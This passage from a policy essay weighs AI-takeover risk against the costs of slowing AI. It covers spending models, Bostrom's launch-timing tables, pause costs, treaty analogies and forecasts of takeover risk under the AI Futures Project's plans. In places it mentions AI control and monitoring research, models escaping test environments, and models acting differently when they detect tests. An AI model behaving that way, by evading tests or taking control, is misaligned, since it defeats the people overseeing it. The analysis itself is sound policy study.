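| 10% | Only a fifth of the risk is removable, instead of half | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| 10% | A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| 10% | One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 5.6% |
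| 20% | None | 23.2% | 12.0% |

With a 1% risk, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Even with a 10% risk, the best amount to spend is zero if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable part. Jones has no data on either number, and such data would be hard to find.

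His conclusion still holds for people who think the danger is fairly large. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the survey didn't ask specifically about the next ten years. At those levels, the corrected model still gives 8% to 16% of GDP a year, but it no longer supports the more surprising claim that a 1% risk is enough.

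*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that people should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk completely, even if it is only around 1%, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks. Like the $10,000 a year in the simple calculation, this figure is a ceiling, and it doesn't show that anyone could buy that much safety.

### Who pays for AI safety, and how much

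America's GDP is about $29 trillion, so 8.3% of it would be $2.4 trillion a year. Actual spending is tiny by comparison, though nobody has a reliable total.

The best figures are for foundations. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports its own commitments in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

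Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving, whose giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses, such as the $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published its AI safety grants by 1 November. A little of the money appears twice, because some funders give to others. The 2025 total also includes $85 million from a Coefficient Giving fund that covers other global catastrophes as well as AI.

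Company and government spending is much harder to find out. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the leading developers spent $400–700 million in 2025 and governments $100–200 million. These numbers deserve little trust, since its estimate for all foundations, $150–250 million, is lower than what Coefficient Giving alone reports. The company figure also includes training models on human feedback, which makes them more useful to customers as well as better behaved. Combining these estimates with Manifund's gives $1.1–1.5 billion for 2025, or about 0.005% of American GDP. Even if the true total is ten times higher, it is still far below 1%.

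The number of people working on AI safety is similarly small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical count comes from a list of 45 organisations, so it probably misses people who work on AI policy elsewhere, such as in government departments.

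### What a large research programme would contain

Some parts of an adequate response already exist on a small scale. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing, and why, from the numbers inside it. Others work on control, which means limiting and monitoring a model so that it can't do much damage even if its aims are bad. AI Forge, a programme run by two American government agencies, funds university research in both areas, with one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

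A bigger programme would also need much better tests. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has offered $5 million for research on subjects including models escaping from test environments and models noticing when someone is testing them. Several funders ran a joint call for work on the safety of many AIs acting together, a problem the Hugging Face incident made much less hypothetical. Theorists would work on questions that don't depend on any particular model, such as corrigibility, or how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

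All these researchers would need computing power, since leading models are difficult to study without the chips to run them. In October, Nvidia committed compute worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The programme would also have to train people. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, has made more than 1,200 small grants, nearly all of them this year, many to people moving into the field.

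Even a very large version of this would cost much less than Jones's sums. Ten thousand technical researchers would be about 17 times as many as there were in 2025. If each cost $1 million a year, including computing power, the total would be $10 billion a year, or 0.03% of American GDP.

### Whether money can buy progress

Yudkowsky's remark that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise is a claim about the effectiveness term in Jones's formula. If he is right that the field can't tell good research from bad, effectiveness could be so low that the best amount to spend is zero.

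There is also a shortage of people to choose the projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few advisers can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably hand out more than $30 million in the first year. The source is a recruitment notice, written to attract applicants, so it may exaggerate the job's importance, but Manifund's numbers are consistent with it. The 13 funders have about 140 people working on AI safety, so each person has to place about $13 million this year.

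One $1 million grant round attracted 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. The number of applications shows that many people want the money, but not that they would use it well.

The objection is strongest for theoretical work on aligning a superintelligence, where a wrong answer can look right for years. It is weaker for security, monitoring and tests, because people can usually see whether a model escaped or a thief got in. Yudkowsky himself doesn't seem to think all grants are pointless, since he and Soares are among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new funding scheme that expects to give away about $45 million in its first round.

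If money buys safety progress only slowly, delaying AI may help more than extra spending. Delay is also the only obvious way to give up several per cent of GDP for AI safety. Most of the 4% of GDP in Jones's pandemic comparison was also forgone output.

### The lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

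His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence permanently gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching now would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

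People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long they should. In the table below, the columns give the chance of catastrophe if people launched superintelligence today, and the rows give the share of that risk that research removes each year.

| Risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
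|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

A rough calculation shows where these waits come from. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year's research cuts it by a tenth, to 18%. The chance of surviving the launch rises from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. This roughly matches the share of people who die during the year, so waiting is barely worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, the same research raises the chance of survival from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%, and a long wait makes sense. If the risk is 5%, the improvement is only about 0.5%, and more people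 would die waiting than the research would save.

The waits are shortest when research is either very slow, so that waiting gains little, or very fast, so that it soon removes most of the risk. They also end while the risk is still high. When research removes 10% of the risk each year, people stop waiting when it reaches about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 95%. Most people would probably hesitate to approve a launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, even if it maximised their life expectancy.

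Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the real system. In one version of his model, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% for a year, and 5% after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause after reaching AGI is about 16 months. He therefore recommends reaching AGI quickly and then slowing down before deploying it widely.

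This supports Amodei's view that an early pause would have achieved little. But the sudden burst of progress is an assumption, and Kokotajlo would presumably choose a much lower rate. People would also have to know roughly how risky the system was. Bostrom allows for this by adding safety tests to his model, which let people launch sooner if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. The tests help only if the people in charge will act on them, and developers can't yet count on an AI system behaving the same way when it detects a test.

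### The financial cost of a pause

In *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), the investor Peter McCluskey, writing as Bayesian Investor, estimated how a pause would affect share prices, partly because he was worried about his own investments. He assumed that an international agency would drastically limit AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its normal rate. He estimated that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8%, or about $20 trillion, and a year later would still be 17.6% lower than without the pause. The leading AI developers would lose 69% of their value and chip companies 56%. Companies outside AI would lose 12% at first but recover nearly all of it within a year.

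The length of the pause makes little difference to the immediate fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. This is probably because McCluskey expects regulation to halve the rate of progress after the pause ends. In his figures, AI revenue is about $1.8 trillion lower during the two years of the pause, but about $175 trillion lower in 2040 alone. So most of the cost comes from slower growth later, and a pause with no lasting slowdown afterwards could cost much less.

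The estimate also assumes that investors are right to expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040 if nobody intervenes. If AI mattered less to the economy, and companies could get most of its value from existing models, the immediate fall would be 18.9%. If AI mattered more, and its value depended heavily on new models, the fall would be 35.9%.

If a life is valued at $10 million, Jones's method implies that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. A pause that cost them $20 trillion would be worthwhile if it reduced their risk of death by 0.6 percentage points. If it cost them $112 trillion, McCluskey's estimate of the present value of the lost AI revenue, it would need to reduce the risk by 3.3 points. Neither figure measures the cost exactly. The $20 trillion is a fall in share prices, which destroys no factories, and the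 $112 trillion leaves out part of what customers gain, including better health. But they suggest that the financial cost alone wouldn't rule out a pause for anyone who thinks the risk is 10% or more and that a pause would remove a good part of it.

The economic loss from a pause may also grow with time. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI will eventually produce nearly all economic growth, so stopping it would be like halting technology itself. The paper compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. If this is right, a pause would do the least economic damage now, but Bostrom and Amodei would expect researchers to learn less from it now than they would later.

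### Assumptions that favour waiting

How much people care about the distant future of their own lives is one of the most important assumptions in Bostrom's model. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain are worth much less, but dying soon is still almost as bad, so they should usually wait longer for superintelligence. With a 50% risk and research that removes 1% of it a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait drops back to zero.

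Better medicine during a pause would justify a longer one, because fewer people would die in the meantime. In the version of Bostrom's model with AGI five years away and a 50% risk, the best pause grows from about 16 months to more than six years if the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists. Bostrom doubts that medicine would improve so quickly without superintelligence, because new treatments need long trials. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about what the weaker AIs allowed under Plan A could do for medicine. To the extent that it is right, a slowdown would lead to fewer deaths than Bostrom's main tables imply, and fewer than a ban that froze AI at its present level.

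People also have different interests. An early launch may be an 85-year-old's only chance of a longer life, whereas a 20-year-old can wait for a safer one. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would favour going faster. He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when a pause would be more useful, and an exemption for national security could push AI development into the armed forces.

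The biggest assumption is that only people alive today matter. Bostrom makes this assumption deliberately, and told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". If future people count equally, extinction is a vastly greater loss, while the loss from a delay stays about the same. Suppose humanity could otherwise last a million years. A one-year delay would then use up a millionth of that time, and would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in a million. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

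If we don't count future generations, the halt of several decades that MIRI would prepare for is hard to justify, even using MIRI's own estimate of the danger. At a 95% risk and with no discounting, the longest wait in Bostrom's main table is about 17 years, for research that removes only 0.1% of the risk each year. At a 99% risk, the same research would justify waiting 58 years, and if research removed none of the risk, it would be best never to launch.

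## Whether a stronger response is attainable and what it would gain

A long delay is a useful target only if governments could agree on one and keep to it. Amodei thought in January that even a substantial slowdown was untenable. Countries have sometimes coordinated on this scale, contrary to a common objection to all such plans, but never over anything quite like AI.

At least four things seem to affect the chances of restricting a technology by agreement: whether outsiders can see someone breaking the rules, how much profit people have to give up, how many parties have to agree, and whether the technology endangers its owner.

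| Case | Visibility of a breach | Profit at stake | Parties that mattered most | Danger to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty (1987) | High, because instruments detect the gases in the air | Small, with substitutes on the way | The main industrial countries and a few chemical companies | Slow, and shared with everyone |
| US-Russian nuclear treaties | High for missiles and bombers | Very little | Two governments | Low, except through war |
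| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | High at declared sites | Iran gained from the end of sanctions | Iran and six powers | Low |
| Wartime alliance (1941–45) | High on the battlefield, low for secret weapons | None | Three governments | Immediate, but from the enemy |
| Climate policy | High | Enormous | Nearly every country | Slow, and shared with everyone |
| Advanced AI | High for big data centres, low for what the chips are doing | Enormous | Two governments and a few developers | Possibly extreme, but disputed |

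### Ozone and climate

In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before anyone had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. They first agreed to halve production and later agreed to an almost complete ban. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

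A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, but CFCs were a small part of their business, and they could sell the replacements. Members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. When factories in eastern China broke the ban in the 2010s, scientists detected the extra gas in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again soon after they reported it.

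An agreement on AI would share one advantage of the agreement on CFCs. The supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer companies than the supply of CFCs did, so members could deny chips to countries that stayed out. But AI developers have no substitute product that would earn them as much as more capable models, and a secret training run releases nothing into the air that scientists could measure.

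Climate policy has been much less successful. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026), Stéphane Chatonsky compares climate change and AI as a company director who invests in AI. Over forty years, he notes, governments have built a scientific panel, the Paris Agreement and compulsory financial disclosures for climate change, but nothing of similar weight for AI. One reason he gives is that people can measure climate change with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, whereas nobody has a reliable way to check whether a very capable AI is aligned.

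Visibility has not been enough to cut emissions, though. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Nearly every business burns fossil fuels or depends on someone who does, and a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. An AI agreement would need far fewer parties, but governments would have much less time to revise it than the decades they have had for climate policy.

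Chatonsky wants an intergovernmental panel on AI that would report about every six months. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI. Faster reports might help, but the climate panel's experience suggests that scientists can agree on a danger long before governments do enough about it.

### Nuclear treaties and the Iran deal

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, and partly because the United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect their allies. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

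Washington and Moscow could agree to limits because each had more than enough weapons to destroy the other and would lose little by giving some up. Each could see the other's missile silos by satellite, and New START, signed in 2010, let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, mainly because of the quarrel over Ukraine, though both sides still had the technical means to check on each other. An AI deal could fail in the same way because of a dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

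The nuclear treaties also had the advantage of two roughly equal sides. Friedman argues that verification cannot settle who keeps the technological lead. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the United States kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the deal as a way to contain China.

When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo about this history, he said one similarity was that the leading power would be holding itself back to get a deal. He also named two differences that should make an AI deal more attractive. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers. And a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home but might be able to use a superintelligence to do it, so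 Americans have a reason to want limits on their own government's AI.

These differences only help if leaders believe in them. A leader who expects a superintelligence to be obedient has more reason to race for it than to build another hundred warheads, because it might give them a decisive advantage, while the extra warheads would change very little.

The United States and China will probably find it easier to agree on some dangers than on others. Both governments want AI to act as its makers intend, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, but many dangerous uses, such as finding unknown software flaws or persuading people to become spies, have military or intelligence value. The same model may be both good at spying and hard to control, so limiting one danger would often mean limiting the other.

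The free-market R Street Institute welcomes talks but opposes signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* warns that binding limits can weaken the countries that honour them and help those that don't. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is a good example, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. But the ban had no inspections, so the example supports inspections as much as it counts against treaties. It also counts less against Plan A, which assumes that both sides will try to cheat.

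Inspections were not enough to preserve the Iran nuclear deal. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments, but the United States left in May 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without anyone's approval. Ratification might have made that harder, although President Bush left a ratified treaty on missile defence in 2002.

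The deal in Plan A begins in 2029, so it would have to survive at least the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, estimates a roughly 35–40% chance that such a deal would collapse or become largely ineffective within five years. The nuclear cases make that estimate seem reasonable, and perhaps a little optimistic.

### An alliance instead of a treaty

Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A with US-Soviet cooperation during the Second World War. The Soviet Union had been close to an ally of Nazi Germany and had attacked Poland and Finland. Once the United States and the Soviet Union shared an enemy, their staffs were in constant contact about who would attack where and who would supply what. The two countries still didn't trust each other, and Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. Under Plan A, he imagines hundreds of officials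 in each government calling each other every day, instead of meeting at a single conference.

This partly answers the complaint that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, because officials who talk every day can resolve many disagreements before they become crises. It may also be a better guide to the start of a deal, when nobody will know which rules are needed.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so neither government needed persuading that the danger was real. The alliance lasted only about four years and broke up soon after the victory. The Americans kept the atomic bomb secret from the Soviets, who stole the design and tested their own bomb in 1949. Plan A would require the two governments to be open about the kind of weapon that the wartime allies hid from each other.

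### Restraint without a treaty

Governments may not need a treaty to slow a technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people overestimate how hard it is to resist a profitable invention. She lists valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics seem to have slowed a great deal. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers paused their own work and then agreed on rules that prohibited certain experiments. Hardly anybody tries to clone people or edit the genes of embryos, even though doing so might give a country a competitive advantage. A Chinese scientist who edited babies' genes went to prison.

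Profitable ideas also stall for much smaller reasons. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure on technology is weaker than people think.

She is similarly modest about what coordination requires. People everywhere avoid eating sand without any treaty, because almost everyone can see that it is a bad idea. If a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, developers who understood this would have no more reason to build one than to eat sand.

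That is true, but a company may earn a lot from every model before the fatal one, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be. The companies also have far more at stake than would-be cloners ever did. Nuclear power, also on Grace's list, is a closer match, since it was a large and valuable industry when orders for new reactors stopped in the United States. France kept building them, and China now builds more than any other country. Americans could accept that, but if the United States slowed AI on its own, they would worry much more about who was still building it.

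Two of Grace's other points hold up better. She thinks people in AI safety apply a double standard when they are willing to spend decades trying to design a safe superintelligence but dismiss slowing down as too ambitious. She also suspects that they treat any measure that can't stop every dangerous project as worthless, although a partial measure may still gain some time. The second point is a good reply to Yudkowsky's claim that partial shutdowns achieve almost nothing. Many of the measures she suggests are ordinary, such as persuading funders to support different research or getting developers to agree in advance when they would pause. She thinks the first guess about whether slowing AI is right should be "probably", and that people should think hard before ruling it out, but she doesn't claim to know the answer.

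### The odds of Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls its proposal "plausible enough to aim for". Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Their written comparison gives 3–15%, which may be lower because it counts only Plan A itself. Hamamoto reports that all five authors who gave estimates consider Plan D, the race at nearly full speed, the most likely, at 25–50%.

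Kokotajlo became a little more hopeful over the summer. On Lawfare's podcast on 3 August, the host said that the attack on Hugging Face had led Kokotajlo to raise his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lower his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo didn't dispute these numbers. Most of the 10 points Plan D lost therefore seem to have gone to alternatives less ambitious than Plan A.

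Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. He summed up their message as "How about not plan D?" OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

Since then, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI have called for limits on the pace of AI, while Trump has rejected global rules. Before the September talks between the United States and China, the Center for American Progress urged both sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it didn't expect a treaty. The two countries agreed on further talks and an alert channel, but not on any limit.

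Timing may be as big an obstacle as willingness. In Plan A, a president elected in 2028 proposes the deal in 2029. But Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that there was about a 50% chance AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If that happened, the step the deal is meant to control would come before the new president took office. Kokotajlo's advice to the senators was more modest than Plan A. He suggested cutting the share of leading developers' compute that goes to AI research from about half to something like 10%, which the United States could do without China.

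Politicians might also do something drastic that isn't Plan A. One reader of the group's announcement thought most politicians see AI and China as separate issues and would have no reason to connect them. If voters became angry enough about AI, the reader expected candidates to compete to offer the simplest solution, which might be to take over the AI companies. The United States once banned alcohol, so extreme measures are possible there, but they may not be the ones experts recommend. Some other readers think a full halt would be easier to get than Plan A, because "don't train new models" is simpler than deciding case by case which models are safe.

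Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, says his first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. His second, which Mowshowitz quotes, was that this may just show how hard the problem is. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, agrees that Plan A isn't likely but thinks weaker versions would still help, because the combination of verification and strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far". If so, getting some of the benefit is more likely than getting Plan A.

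### What a modest improvement would be worth

Greenblatt's 2025 plans form five tiers, A to E, each needing less political will than the one before. In tier A, international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. In tier B, the American government secures one to three years. In tier C, the leading company spends two to nine months on alignment, then quickly hands the work over to AIs in what might be a "janky" way. In tier D, the company has little interest in the problem, and a small team with limited compute gets what safety research it can out of the AIs and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. In tier E, almost nobody is trying, and the priority is to create some political will.

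Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7% in tier A and 75% in tier E, an average difference of 17 percentage points between adjacent tiers. Moving ten percentage points of probability from one tier to the next safer one would therefore lower the total risk by about 1.7 points on average.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 comparison includes the estimates needed to calculate the total takeover risk across the plans. Lifland estimated the risk under each plan, and five authors, including Greenblatt, estimated how likely each plan was. The table uses the midpoint of Hamamoto's range of odds for each plan, scaled to add up to 100%. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C in which American regulation, not just the leading company, slows development by at least two months.

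| Plan | Chance that it happens | Takeover risk if it does | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 10% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| B, sabotage of China | 13% | 50% | 6.5 points |
| C+, American regulation | 18% | 55% | 9.9 points |
| C, leading company uses some of its lead | 17% | 60% | 10.2 points |
| D, race | 42% | 75% | 31.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 60.9% |

The table leaves out a full halt and anything worse than Plan D, which together would get about a tenth of the probability.

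If ten percentage points of probability moved from Plan D to Plan C, the total risk would fall from 60.9% to 59.4%. If they moved to Plan A instead, it would fall to 56.2%. By Jones's method, even the smaller reduction of 1.5 points would be worth about $50 trillion to Americans, assuming a takeover would kill everyone.

Moving up a step isn't always an improvement. Plan B has a slightly lower takeover risk than Plan C+, but it involves sabotaging a nuclear power, and the table doesn't include the risk of war.

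Plan D accounts for more than half of the total risk. If safety work inside the racing companies lowered Plan D's risk from 75% to 65%, the total would fall by 4.2 points, nearly as much as if ten points of probability moved from Plan D to Plan A. This is consistent with Greenblatt's 2025 conclusion that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, and that staff and leaders at AI companies therefore matter a great deal.

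On the other hand, people want more than to avoid a takeover. Lifland puts the chance of a "great future" at 42% under Plan A and 10% under Plan D. With the odds in the table, Plan A is only about a quarter as likely as Plan D, but it would contribute as much to the total chance of a great future.

All these numbers are judgements rather than measurements, because no one has ever observed an AI takeover. Lifland is confident only that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The forecasters have some track record. Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, but predicting next year's models correctly is weak evidence that a forecaster's takeover estimates are right.

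The calculation also assumes that pushing the world into a better plan would lower risk to the level associated with that plan, which may be too optimistic. Governments would be most likely to adopt Plan A after a frightening accident or clear evidence of danger, and either would make everyone more careful anyway. If campaigners got the same law passed without either, officials might enforce it less seriously, and it might reduce risk less.

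### The risk that would remain

Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, but he supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising his interview, quote him as calling this "playing Russian roulette with everyone". The odds are similar, since one loaded chamber in six gives a risk of about 17%. He thinks that people could probably solve alignment if they carried out the plan really well, but that in reality they won't solve it in time.

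The plan's written comparison is less optimistic: individual authors put the risk of a takeover under Plan A at between 19% and 30%. The two sets of figures may differ because Kokotajlo was picturing a better version of the plan, or because he had changed his mind. Greenblatt's 7% for tier A is lower than either set, but it applies to a level of international effort rather than this particular proposal.

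Plan A therefore fails Scher and colleagues' standard of a risk below 10%, according to its authors' own numbers. Under that standard, it would be acceptable only if nothing safer were achievable.

### If alignment is easier or harder

The benefit of a slowdown depends mostly on how much extra time alignment needs. If it needs six months, a company with a nine-month lead could solve it in tier C, and a ten-year slowdown would add little safety. If it needs two years, tier B might be enough. If it needs eight, only tier A provides the time, and the agreement would have to last nearly that long. If it needs forty, no tier is long enough. Plan A therefore helps most if alignment is hard but not extremely hard.

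How much a stronger response would reduce the risk depends on whose estimates are used. Kokotajlo puts the takeover risk under Plan D at 90% and Greenblatt puts it at 45%, but their estimates for Plan A are much closer. Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total risk by about six or seven points on Kokotajlo's numbers, but by no more than about two and a half points on Greenblatt's.

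If alignment is easy, the gain could be tiny. For example, if the risk were 5% in a race and 2% under Plan A, the same ten points would reduce total risk by only 0.3 points. Under Bostrom's model, the best delay would then be less than a year.

If alignment were extremely hard, Plan A might lower the risk only from, for example, 99% to 90%. Raising the chance of Plan A by ten percentage points would then lower the overall risk by just 0.9 points, unless the slowdown convinced people to stop altogether, as Soares hopes it might. A halt would lower the risk far more, because nobody would build a superintelligence that could take over, but it would have to last for decades. New START lasted 15 years and the Iran deal barely two, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than fifty.

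## Whether comparison with a sane world is fair

The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't expect it to happen, and Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to adopt the halt he called for in *TIME*. It may seem unfair to judge real governments and companies by responses that even their proponents think unlikely.

Some critics say that people who write these benchmarks confuse what they want with what they expect, or compare flawed institutions with imaginary ones. Others point out that partly achieving an ideal can be worse than changing nothing, and that the word "sane" assumes one side's estimate of the danger is right.

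### Aims and predictions in one story

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked part-time for the AI Futures Project for about a year, mostly criticising drafts of Plan A. The group asked him to write up the objections it had not resolved, and he published them at the launch as "Selective Optimism", which Mowshowitz discusses at length.

Ngo calls Plan A an "optimistic forecast", something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. Such a story leaves out whatever its writers consider too unlikely or too bad. The writers may want what they include, may not mind it, or may dislike it but see no way to avoid it.

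Ngo's main example is the handover to AI. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo would want this to go far more slowly, because most people could not understand and consent to it in that time. But he can't tell whether the group thinks 2040 is the best date, the most realistic date in a good future, or the date people would most easily accept. He is also unsure how to read the promise of "five centuries in five years" of progress during the slowdown. He isn't sure anybody wants that, including people who campaign for faster AI.

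He also thinks the mixture does harm. If the best-known plan from people worried about AI sets the handover of power for 2040, anyone who asks for more time looks extreme. He advised the group to remove every date after the start of the deal.

The group has conceded part of this. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, it says it should have separated description from recommendation more clearly, though it considers the problem inherent in the format. It wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to clear this up, and Larsen has pointed readers to it. Hamamoto reports that the scenario's front page also presents adopting Plan A as the recommendation and what happens afterwards as the prediction.

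That line doesn't help much with the handover, because people would partly choose the date. Mowshowitz says the group would prefer a slower handover than the one in its story. If so, Ngo was right that readers could not have worked this out.

The format is easier to defend than this particular date. The response to Krier argues that most AI policy papers avoid making real claims about the future, while a year-by-year story has to make them. While writing, the group often found that two ideas it liked were inconsistent. For example, it wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outdo the best programmers, but then realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist, a problem that a vaguer proposal could have hidden indefinitely. It went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology.

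Peter McCluskey, who largely endorses the group's advice, describes the result in *Plan A by AI 2040* as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". He expects it to make the future look more understandable than it will be, as most science fiction does. So it seems fair to judge a government against the proposed deal, but not against every detail of the decade that follows.

Ngo also finds the plan selectively pessimistic. It treats a race with China as the default, and he fears that this helps to cause one. He expects AI to frighten the American and Chinese governments mainly through its domestic effects. Republicans worry about censorship, Democrats about the power of technology billionaires, and Chinese leaders about unrest. He compares the plan's reasoning to the mathematician John von Neumann's case for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Ngo thinks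 von Neumann trusted an abstract game-theoretic model too much and overlooked the practical obstacles that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from war.

Larsen replied, according to Mowshowitz, that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, so the plan has to acknowledge this. That is a sensible way to address Washington, but it means that part of the benchmark reflects what its readers already believe, which people in a saner world might not. The group has since moved some way towards Ngo's position by suggesting that the United States start by limiting its own companies.

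### The nirvana objection

The economist Harold Demsetz made the classic complaint about comparing real institutions with ideal ones. Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in invention and that governments or other nonprofit bodies should pay for more of it. Demsetz replied in 1969 that Arrow had measured the market against a perfect outcome that no institution achieves. He called this the "nirvana approach" and said economists should compare real institutions with each other.

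Demsetz named three fallacies that he thought follow from comparing real institutions with an ideal. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to show that the market falls short and conclude, without checking, that the government would do better. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore what it would cost to fix the shortfall. The "people could be different" fallacy is to treat ordinary human traits, such as a dislike of risk, as faults in an institution.

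Talk about sane worlds often assumes different people or better institutions than we have. In Yudkowsky's "surviving world", for example, half the would-be string theorists work on alignment, which would take people with different interests from ours. Similarly, anyone who lists the failings of AI companies and then calls for regulators still has to show that actual regulators would do better, and the secret American testing framework is not encouraging.

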